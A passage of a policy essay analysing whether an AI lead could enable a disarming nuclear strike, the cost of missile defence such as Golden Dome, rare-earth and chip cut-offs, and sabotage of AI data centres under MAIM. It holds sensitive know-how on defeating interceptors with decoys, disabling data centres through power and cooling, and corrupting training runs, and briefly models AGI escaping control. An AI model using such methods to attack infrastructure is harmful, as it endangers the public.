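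A shared failure would also be much worse. When the attempts are independent, about four in five failures to destroy all ten submarines leave just one, while a shared failure could leave all ten. Even one surviving submarine would be terrible, since Pimpale's figures of 10 to 20 missiles per submarine and up to eight warheads per missile imply it could carry 80 to 160 warheads.

### No full rehearsal

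An attacker could test some of its methods in peacetime, for example by following submarines or by checking whether its AI had correctly located a launcher. But it could never practise the whole attack, which would have to destroy submarines, launchers and silos at almost the same time while the rival tried to stop it. It couldn't safely test its malware on the rival's command network either, and a copy of that network would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it.

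AI could simulate the attack thousands of times with different assumptions, which might expose many mistakes. But a simulation can't include a countermeasure that nobody on the attacker's side has thought of. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who believed it might not be willing to order the attack.

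Pimpale suggests that a leader might not have to attack, because its rival might give in if the leader openly demonstrated that it could disarm the rival. This would avoid a nuclear war, but the demonstration would also show the rival what to counter and give it time to do so. The leader would have to convince the rival with a capability it had never fully tested, and would have to be willing to attack if the rival refused to give in.

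### When an attack would seem worth the risk

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how valuable victory would have to be. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the chance that the first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The expected value of an attack is

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

If waiting is worth zero, attacking is better only when *V* is greater than

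***V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π**

The table shows this threshold for invented values of *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000.

| Chance of success (π) | Victory must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 683 |
| 87% | 161 |
| 95% | 63 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 |

At a 60% chance of success, victory has to be worth about two-thirds as much as the damage from retaliation to justify an attack. At 99%, it has to be worth only 2% as much. Even raising the chance from 95% to 99% cuts this threshold by more than two-thirds. As π, the chance of success, nears 1, the damage drops out of the formula and only the cost of attacking remains.

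Overconfidence is therefore especially dangerous when the chance of success is close to 100%. An attacker that believed its chance was 99% when it was actually 95% would attack for a prize less than a third as valuable as the formula requires.

Waiting may also have a negative value. If the leader expects to lose 50 by waiting, perhaps because its rival is about to catch up or attack first, the threshold at a 95% chance of success falls from 63 to about 11. Fear could therefore lead it to favour an attack even if the attack's chance of success had not improved.

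Tan uses this formula mainly to contrast nuclear deterrence with the race to AGI, where he assumes no credible second strike is possible. In his model, the first state to deploy a controllable AGI dominates its rival completely. If the AGI escapes control, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it. The harm therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, so it deters neither state.

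This assumes that deploying AGI would end the rival's ability to retaliate, which is the most important question. Deploying AGI doesn't destroy a rival's submarines. If Pimpale is right that the preparations would take years, the rival could still retaliate during that time, and the leader would eventually have to weigh the gains from attacking against the damage from retaliation, as in any nuclear standoff. That damage would not cancel out, because the leader could avoid it by not attacking.

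Tan's own model shows how much depends on the assumption. He uses *S* for the share of AGI's value that goes to the second state, and finds that a state prefers to deploy first when the total value exceeds

*I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Here *I* is the cost of investing in AGI, π is the chance that it stays under control, and *S* is the second state's share of the economic gains. Tan expects *S* to be about zero. If nuclear weapons let the second state keep a share of 0.4, the threshold becomes five times as high, and it rises without limit as *S* approaches one half. But nuclear weapons might protect a country's independence without securing it close to 40% of the gains, so the real effect could be much smaller. Tan's assumption of a near-zero share is most plausible if AGI could stop retaliation through hacking alone, or if a fast takeoff gave the rival no time to respond.

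### How many surviving weapons are enough to deter

The formula treats an attack as either a success or a failure, but an attack could also destroy most of an arsenal and leave the rest. Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. An attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave about 60.

Most academics who study the question think destroying most of a rival's nuclear forces would not be a meaningful victory, according to Winter-Levy. Even a tenth of the Chinese or Russian arsenal could devastate the United States, so they see little point in slightly improving terrible odds. They also consider the attempt dangerous because it gives the rival reasons to build more weapons and put them on higher alert.

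The opposing view, known as damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters argue that losing two cities is vastly different from losing twenty. They also argue that a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States can limit its own losses. On this view, a country that leads in AI could gain useful power over its rival long before it could find every one of the rival's nuclear weapons.

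The two sides disagree about what losses leaders would accept, and better sensors can't resolve that disagreement. Much depends on the alternative to attacking. In peacetime, it is hard to imagine an American president accepting the loss of even two cities to win control over China's policies. But a president convinced that a Chinese attack was coming anyway might see reducing the losses from twenty cities to two as an overwhelming reason to strike first. The ability to find some but not all of a rival's weapons therefore seems more likely to turn a crisis into a nuclear war than to let the country ahead in AI dictate terms in peacetime.

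The rival can also build more weapons. The Pentagon forecasts that China may have 1,000 warheads by 2030. An attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave 100, and the attacker would have to destroy 94% to leave only 60.

Pimpale thinks a government that had lost nearly all its weapons but kept most of its cities might negotiate rather than retaliate, since retaliating would invite attacks on those cities. This is a good reason for an attacker to spare the rival's leaders, even though killing them would delay a launch. If they were dead, there might be nobody with the authority to surrender, and the decision whether to retaliate could fall to a submarine commander with sealed orders.

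## Missile defence and the cost of defeating it

A leader that struck first and missed one submarine could face 80 to 160 nuclear warheads. It would then need to shoot them down.

The United States has spent more than $400 billion, in 2020 dollars, on missile defence since 1957. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), none of the resulting systems has proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

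### Three chances to stop a missile

A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its flight has three phases, and each gives the defence a different opportunity.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defence | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3–5 minutes | The flame is easy to see, and the warheads and decoys are still on board | Interceptors must already be close by |
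| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts, and one base can cover a huge area | Decoys fly exactly like warheads |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under a minute | Air slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads | Each battery protects only a small area |

To hit a missile in its boost phase, an interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft must usually be within about 500 km of the intercept point, and it must launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. Much of Russia and China is too far inland for this, so only interceptors in orbit could reach missiles launched there.

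In midcourse there is no air to slow anything down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The rival can also put the warhead itself inside a balloon, so that everything looks alike. American interceptors release a "kill vehicle", a small craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. According to an earlier analysis by Laura Grego, who co-chaired the study, the warhead and the objects around it appear to this craft only as points until a few seconds before impact. A rival could also blind some tracking radars by exploding a warhead in space. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km wide, which those radars can't see through.

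The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so of flight. A battery that waits until then can protect one city or military base but not a whole country. Some warheads can also manoeuvre, which makes it hard to predict where an interceptor should meet them. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre over long distances in the upper atmosphere, but they are heavy. Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads or only three gliders, according to Pimpale.

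The success of Patriot and similar systems against Iran is a poor guide to defence against intercontinental missiles. Intercontinental warheads travel at more than 7 km per second, over twice as fast as the medium-range missiles Iran fired at Israel in April 2024. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60–80% of the ballistic missiles that didn't fail on their own. This was enough to limit the damage to air bases, but even one of the remaining missiles would have caused a catastrophe if it had carried a nuclear weapon to a city.

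### How many warheads get through

If the defence makes *k* independent attempts to stop each of *N* warheads, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number that get through is

***N* × (1 − *p*)^*k***

Suppose a rival fires 500 warheads and each attempt to intercept one has a 90% chance of success. On average, 50 warheads get through if the defender makes one attempt per warhead, and 5 get through if it makes two. Even with three attempts per warhead, there is about a 39% chance that at least one reaches its target.

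Flaws that all interceptors share limit missile defence, just as shared flaws limit a search for submarines. If 4% of about 500 warheads look like decoys to every interceptor, about 20 will get through however many interceptors the defence has.

Decoys also use up interceptors. If the rival adds ten decoys for each of its 500 warheads, the defence faces 5,500 objects. If it can't tell which are warheads, it needs 11,000 interceptors to make two attempts at each object, instead of 1,000 for the warheads alone. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles in midcourse and would fire four or five at each object, so it has enough for about ten objects.

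After a disarming strike, however, a leader in AI would face far fewer than 500 warheads. Pimpale expects AI to make it affordable to build hundreds of interceptor missiles, each with tens of kill vehicles. He thinks such a force could very probably stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each, a total of 320.

Missile defence depends heavily on telling warheads from decoys. Suppose the leader has 300 interceptor missiles that each carry 30 kill vehicles, for a total of 9,000. Suppose also that each kill vehicle has a 55% chance of success, the figure Pimpale gives for today's interceptors. With ten decoys per warhead, the leader can attack each object only twice, and about 65 warheads get through. If it could recognise every decoy, it could attack each warhead 28 times, and almost certainly no warheads would get through unless the attempts shared a flaw.

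Pimpale suggests using lasers to find the decoys. A pulse of laser light turns a thin layer of an object's surface to vapour, which pushes the object slightly. The push changes the course of a balloon decoy but barely moves a heavy warhead. A rival could make its decoys heavier, but then each missile could carry fewer of them.

AI could also help identify decoys by comparing data from many sensors. But it would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a rival could manipulate its own missile tests so that an AI system monitoring them would learn the wrong patterns.

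### Interceptors in orbit

A defence that destroys missiles in the boost phase doesn't have to deal with decoys. But interceptors in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors would be needed in orbit to defend against two North Korean missiles.

| Missile | To stop one | To stop ten fired in quick succession |
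|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | At least 400 | About 4,000 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | At least 1,600 | About 16,000 |

The solid-fuel missile finishes its boost phase sooner, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors. These figures assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically, leaving no time to check whether the launch is really an attack. The study leaves out Russian and Chinese missiles, which, according to the study, would probably be much harder to stop.

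The number of interceptors needed grows with the size of the salvo because each one works only once. Missiles launched from widely separated places are easier to stop, since different interceptors are near each of them. Mobile launchers, which carry one missile each, are therefore less of a problem than a submarine, which can fire about one missile a minute from the same place. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors for each missile in a salvo, a higher figure than the study's, and so concludes that a leader would need 100,000 to stop ten.

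### The price of Golden Dome

The United States is already planning a national missile defence, called Golden Dome, whose original design includes interceptors in orbit. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like the one President Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), about $730 billion of this would pay for enough interceptors in orbit to destroy roughly ten missiles, which works out to about $73 billion per missile.

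CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which is within the American Physical Society's range for stopping ten missiles. The thin air at that height would drag them down after about five years, so the United States would need to build about 30,000 over 20 years, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7,800 Space Interceptors in $1.2 Trillion Missile*. Each would cost about $24 million on average.

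The administration's estimate is much lower than CBO's $1.2 trillion. Trump announced a price of $175 billion in May 2025, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, later raised it to $185 billion (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). Guetlein says outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). CBO calls its figure an estimate for one possible design, because the Pentagon has published so few details.

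Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute explains the gap differently. He told Defense One, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, that the administration must not be building what Trump's order described. This view has some support, since Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that orbital interceptors might be left out of the final design because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Without them, Golden Dome would rely on the midcourse and terminal phases, where the main problems are decoys and the small area each battery can protect.

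Trump wants the system to be working by 2028. In September 2026 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* still described it as "under consideration" and more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from about 35 years earlier to put interceptors in orbit. Even the version CBO priced could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

### Pimpale's argument that AI could make defence cheap

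The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's June 2026 example, a rival can build another nuclear missile for $1 million, while the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, so the rival can always afford to build more missiles than the leader can stop.

If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost would fall to 0.1. The leader would then have good reason to keep building interceptors, and the rival would ruin itself trying to keep up. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

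His main evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of the total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, but also fuel, test sites and hardware |
| Administration and sales | 21–22% | Finance, law, contracts and other office work |
| Making and launching products | 31–51% | Technicians, materials and parts, but also engineers who manage production and testing |

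Much of what these companies buy may also be expensive because of the mental work behind it. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, whose cost is spread over few sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they need more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

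In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a leader in AI could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit for about $20 billion. The interceptors would cost $10 billion, at $100,000 each, and launching them would cost another $10 billion if each weighed a tonne and reusable rockets cut launch costs to $100 per kilogram. The total is about 2.5% of annual US defence spending.

### How much of the cost AI could remove

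The rocket companies' accounts support a much smaller saving than the one in Pimpale's example. If AI made all research, development and administration free, rockets would still cost 31–51% as much as they do now. If it also halved the cost of making and launching them, they would cost about a sixth to a quarter as much. To cut the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, AI would have to remove 99% of the cost.

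Cheaper parts and mass production could reduce the price further, so the tenfold saving he forecasts is plausible. But that would only lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Pimpale's estimate for ground-based interceptors has a similar weakness. He expects their price to fall from about $70 million to $3 million, but thinks a company like SpaceX could cut the current price by three quarters without AI. AI would then account for the remaining, roughly sixfold reduction. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual work. With the silo included, the price falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. He suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to share this cost.

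Testing may also be hard to speed up. The Pentagon made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle on its present interceptors, and cancelled the latest in 2019 after its cost tripled. Rushing caused some of the trouble, since the government installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an interception test. Better engineering might have prevented some failures, but engineers would still have to test whether an AI-designed interceptor could hit something in space. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace of development. He is also unsure how much AI could help factories produce hundreds of thousands of interceptors of consistent quality, because much of the knowledge required comes from experience.

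Launching 100,000 tonnes would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes, or nearly one flight a day for three years. At the present price of about $1,600 per kilogram, the launches would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion. But launch is a smaller part of the problem than it used to be, and analysts cited in Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) think the interceptors now account for most of the cost, which supports Pimpale's focus on making them cheaper.

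Pimpale's estimate of $20 billion could be far too low and the project would still be affordable. Replacing the interceptors every five years would raise the cost to $80 billion over 20 years. If the true cost were ten times that, the leader would pay $40 billion a year, or about 5% of the present American defence budget. A government might well pay that for protection against nuclear retaliation.

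### What a rival with slightly older AI could do

A leader may need many interceptors for each extra missile its rival builds. The ratio is therefore

**interceptors needed per extra missile × price of an interceptor ÷ price of a missile**

The table starts with Pimpale's two cases and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Interceptors per missile | Interceptor price | Missile price | Ratio |
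|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| AI lowers only the leader's costs | 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| AI also makes the rival's missiles ten times cheaper | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 |
| The missile carries one warhead and ten decoys, and the leader fires twice at each object | 22 | $100,000 | $1 million | 2.2 |
| The interceptors are in orbit, and the rival adds a liquid-fuel missile to a salvo | 400 | $100,000 | $1 million | 40 |

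The second case requires the rival's costs to stay the same, which seems unlikely with a lead of four to nine months. Pimpale thinks a leader would need three to five years to build the defence. For most of that time, the rival would have AI as good as the leader had at the start. Missiles are aerospace products too, so the rival could use it to make similar savings on design and administration. The argument is stronger if the leader's advantage grows to several years, or against Russia, which Pimpale expects to depend on open models several years behind the frontier.

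Intercontinental missiles also cost far more than $1 million, which helps the leader. In the last case, the ratio would fall to 1 if each missile cost $40 million, or $160 million if the missiles used solid fuel.

The best reply to these objections is that missile defence would follow a disarming strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to build 20 for one more to survive. That would divide every ratio in the table by 20, so the ratio with ten decoys would fall from 2.2 to 0.11. But the rival could spend its money on the weapons most likely to survive. It could keep more submarines at sea, for example, and have several fire from the same area to overwhelm the interceptors above.

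A rival could also avoid missile defences altogether:

- **Underwater.** Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and explode near a coastal city. Pimpale thinks sonar could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could destroy it.
- **At low altitude.** Russia's Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a theoretically unlimited range. Russia could launch it from deep inside its own territory.
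- **From nearby ships.** A short-range missile launched just off the coast would give the defence very little time.
- **By smuggling.** Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into the country. A rival would have to hide its bombs before the war, and their discovery could start one.

Pimpale also considers bombs designed to produce as much fallout as possible, which a rival would explode on its own soil. He doubts that they would deter a distant leader, because most of the fallout would land near the explosion.

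These methods would probably deliver fewer warheads than a missile force, and some might fail completely. But a leader trying to escape retaliation would need to stop all of them, and cheap space-based interceptors could not stop a bomb in a harbour.

### Building where everyone can see

Rivals respond to a missile defence before it works. The American Physical Society points out that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but it affects the arms race immediately. Russia has announced the Poseidon, Burevestnik and Sarmat weapons as answers to American defences that can deal with only about ten objects. China may be building hundreds of new silos partly in response to the same defences.

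A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would be impossible to overlook. Pimpale thinks a leader could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as data centres, but doesn't think it could hide interceptors that way. Some might fit inside satellites with a civilian purpose, but the leader would still have to test them against missiles in flight.

During construction, the rival would have several years to add missiles and decoys or to develop weapons that could destroy satellites. Pimpale thinks the leader could use its better AI to counter each of these measures faster than the rival could produce new ones. This seems most likely when the response requires new software for interceptors already in orbit. If it requires another 50,000 interceptors, the leader would again have to wait for them to be built and launched.

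The rival would also have a reason to act before the defence was finished. If it expected to be unable to retaliate four years from now, it would be better placed to threaten or fight a war now than later. Pimpale expects this fear to push states to launch on warning, challenge each other's satellites, and target the AI and chip industries behind the project. A partly built constellation would be especially tempting to attack, because it would threaten the rival's deterrent without yet protecting the leader from retaliation.

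A treaty could reduce this danger. From 1972 to 2002, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pimpale doubts that a country far ahead in AI would agree to similar limits, since only its rival would benefit. But the leader would also have a reason to sign if it expected its rival to attack before the defence was ready.

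## Sabotage, strikes and trade cut-offs against the leader

If a leader needs several years to build robot factories or missile defences, its rivals have that long to stop it. Even with weaker AI, they can steal the leader's model, cut off its supplies, hack its data centres or, at worst, bomb them.

Espionage is the mildest measure a rival can take against the leader. A rival that copies the leader's model removes much of the lead without damaging anything, and the leader may never find out. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the recommendation, concedes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets. Every harsher measure also depends on spying, because a saboteur has to know where the project runs and how close it is to success.

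### Chips and rare earths

States already use trade cut-offs in peacetime. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Sales stopped, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, and Washington relented three months later. It has since agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

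A complete cut-off from Nvidia's chips would hurt China for years, since Nvidia will probably still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. But in that case the leader is cutting off a follower. A follower can do the same to the leader only if it supplies something the leader can't easily replace.

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strongest permanent magnets, and makes a similar share of the magnets. These magnets are in the motors of drones, robots and electric cars, and in guided missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to stop a car plant in Chicago for a week.

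The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and aircraft-engine technology, and by early July both governments had eased their controls. In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, which would have covered even foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two sides suspended their newest measures for a year.

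Neither country made the other give in, but China showed that it could stop a foreign factory within weeks. Replacing Chinese supply takes far longer. The Pentagon put $400 million into the American producer MP Materials in July 2025, and the company's new magnet plant is due to start up in 2028. Japan, whose supply China interrupted in 2010, still bought more than half of its rare earths from China over a decade later.

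A rare-earth ban would do the most damage to a leader that was trying to turn better AI into millions of robots and drones. It would do little to stop the AI itself, and a leader with a large stockpile of magnets could keep its most important factories running. Each time China restricts exports, it also gives the affected countries a reason to find other suppliers, so its restrictions may be less effective in ten years than they were in 2025.

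Taiwan is a more serious weakness for an American lead in AI, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese blockade could cut off the chips for new data centres, though existing data centres would keep running. It would also bring China and the United States close to war.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues explain how the threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain a leader under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The reasoning goes like this:

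1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects. It needs to know where the main data centres are, what they are being used for, and whether AI there has begun to improve itself with little human help.
2. If a state sees a bid for superintelligence, it has reason to fear both success and failure. A rival that controls the superintelligence might dominate it, and a rival that loses control might endanger everyone.
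3. The state threatens to disable the project. It might begin with covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider or quietly corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the site's power supply or cooling by hacking, and after that with missiles.
4. The leader expects to lose the project before it pays off, and therefore holds back.

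Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney therefore treats the theory as a forecast of what states will do and breaks it into claims that can be judged separately. For example, if China would not attack, the United States has little reason to be deterred.

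The comparison with nuclear deterrence is only partly right. A nuclear state threatens to destroy its enemy's cities, and no gain makes up for that. A state that practises MAIM threatens mainly to make a project fail, after which the leader can try again. Suppose success is worth *V*, a failed or successful attempt costs *c*, and rivals have a probability *m* of stopping it. Ignoring any wider war, an attempt is worth making when

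**(1 − *m*)*V* > *c***

If *V* is 1,000 and *c* is 50, the leader will hold back only if it thinks its rivals have more than a 95% chance of stopping it. The more valuable superintelligence looks, the more likely the sabotage has to be to succeed. The threat is much stronger if the leader also fears losing other things, such as its power grid, or if it could get most of the benefits of superintelligence through a joint project.

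### Objections to MAIM

Nobody has agreed on the red lines that would mark a bid for dominance. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge without a distinct or observable moment of arrival. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out which projects they would treat as destabilising, agree on a ladder of responses, and make their data centres more transparent to each other. Their account suggests one possible line, the point at which AI carries out AI research without people. This is a sensible choice because a lead might suddenly grow at that point. But companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so two governments could easily disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line.

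**Hidden and dispersed projects.** A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, but its purpose is much easier to conceal because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a military model. A leader could also spread its work over many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave no short list of targets. They also expect racing to make states more secretive. A defender of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can reply that the largest projects still employ thousands of people, any of whom might talk. That seems fair for the next few years, though the argument gets weaker as AI replaces the staff.

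It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate the leader's AI programme. Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt it in their 2025 article *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and it will look harder for intruders after the first attack. However, even temporary sabotage can matter. If a rival is seven months behind, delaying the leader by seven months is enough for the rival to catch up, and it could then try to sabotage the leader again.

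A strike by China or the United States on the other could escalate to nuclear war, since both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something "ostensibly harmless". If the leader also doubts that its rival would go to war, it won't take the threat of a missile strike seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people and be less likely to start a general war. This would make the threat more believable, but for the same reason it would make a strike more tempting.

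Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would protect a country against sabotage by anyone, but it is difficult to combine with MAIM, which works only as long as each side's AI projects are easy to sabotage. A leader that makes its data centres harder to damage may only be protecting itself, but a rival could think it is preparing a bid for dominance.

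### Data centres as targets

The largest data centres are attractive targets because so much computing is in one place. Colossus 2 cost nearly $36 billion, and a raid there could hit 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An attacker could shut the site down without destroying the chips by damaging the transformers, turbines or cooling plant, because the chips can't run without electricity and quickly overheat without cooling. Rebuilding could take well over a year, and longer if the site had to wait for new turbines.

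Iran attacked commercial data centres during the 2026 war. Early on 1 March, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and shortly afterwards a drone near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon confirmed all three incidents in a statement quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and in some places water from firefighting caused further damage.

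Banks, businesses and government bodies lost services they relied on. Amazon advised customers to restore their data from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Two days after the attack, Amazon said it was making progress with repairs in the Emirates but gave no date for finishing them, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

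Iran claimed it targeted the AWS site in Bahrain to learn what role such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that they have not disclosed whether the attacks affected them. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* states that the strikes knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but neither Amazon nor the military has confirmed this.

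These attacks show that a state will hit commercial data centres in a war and that drones can disable them. They are a poor test of whether a rival could stop a leading AI programme, because the damaged sites were close to Iran and customers could move to other regions. New Carlisle, the largest AI data centre, is in Indiana, far beyond the reach of small drones launched from China. An attacker would have to smuggle weapons into the United States or fire long-range missiles, which American commanders might mistake for a nuclear attack.

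A simple estimate shows how much a successful attack might cost the leader. If its computing capacity doubles every *d* months and an attack destroys a share *f* of it, rebuilding at the old rate takes

***d* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))**

The capacity of the largest data centre has recently been doubling every seven months. At that rate, losing half of all capacity would set the leader back seven months, about as long as the average American lead over China. Losing 90% would set it back 23 months. The delay would be longer if the attack also hit chip plants or power stations, and shorter if the leader could take over chips from ordinary businesses. The attacker would have to expect strikes on its own data centres, so it might end up no closer to the leader.

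### The proposal to study strikes on China

In its report of 27 August 2026, CNAS recommended that the United States "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also called for better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and for diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI.

Stokes discusses sabotage by physical infiltration or hacking, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. At an event on 3 September, he said that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The report lists preventive strikes among the options to consider, but recommends only studying them. TechRadar's headline about bombing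 Chinese data centres gave a different impression.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of what they might be used for in future. China's state-run Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers*, described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the global digital order would collapse once countries could label each other's supercomputers or power grids strategic threats.

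Governments have good reason to study the options in advance, since a government that first considered them in a crisis would probably judge them badly. An exercise might also persuade officials that none of the options would work. But if the United States treats a rival getting close to AGI as grounds for bombing, China could apply the same rule to American data centres, perhaps sooner, because the United States has the leading models and by far the most computing power.

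### Why sabotage has to come early

Suppose that *T* months pass between the first clear sign of a bid for dominance and the point at which nobody can stop it. The rival needs *W* months to notice the sign and be convinced by it, then *P* months to prepare and carry out an attack. The attack is in time only if

***W* + *P* < *T***

The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | Time until it is too late (*T*) | Time to be convinced (*W*) | Time to attack (*P*) | Result |
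|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months to spare |
| Fast takeoff | 3 months | 2 months | 6 months | 5 months too late |
| Fast takeoff, attack prepared in advance | 3 months | 2 months | 2 weeks | 2 weeks to spare |

An attack on the leader's data centres achieves less once a model has been trained, because the results of AI development are easy to move. During training, destroying the data centre can stop or delay the model. Afterwards, the leader can copy the model to dozens of sites and use it to search its networks for hidden malware. If the leader has already used the model to design weapons, destroying the data centre won't destroy the designs or any weapons built from them. A late attack might still be useful because it could shrink the leader's AI workforce, but it would no longer restore the earlier balance of power.

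An attack can also come too early. Two years before a possible breakthrough, the rival has only ambiguous evidence, and its own allies might see an attack as plain aggression. The rival would need to wait until the evidence was convincing but act while an attack could still work. That period may last a year or more if progress is gradual, but there may be no such period in a fast takeoff.

A rival can prepare an attack long before deciding whether to carry it out, for example by hiding malware in the leader's power grid. This makes the threat more credible if the leader knows about the preparation in general terms. But a leader that finds the malware has to guess whether it is meant for deterrence or for an imminent attack. Preparation also removes much of the time a government would have to discover that it had misread the evidence.

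### When fear of a lead causes a war

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race involves three dangers: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. War is a danger partly because AI's effect on the balance of power is hard to measure, so both sides may believe they would win. A state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its forces.

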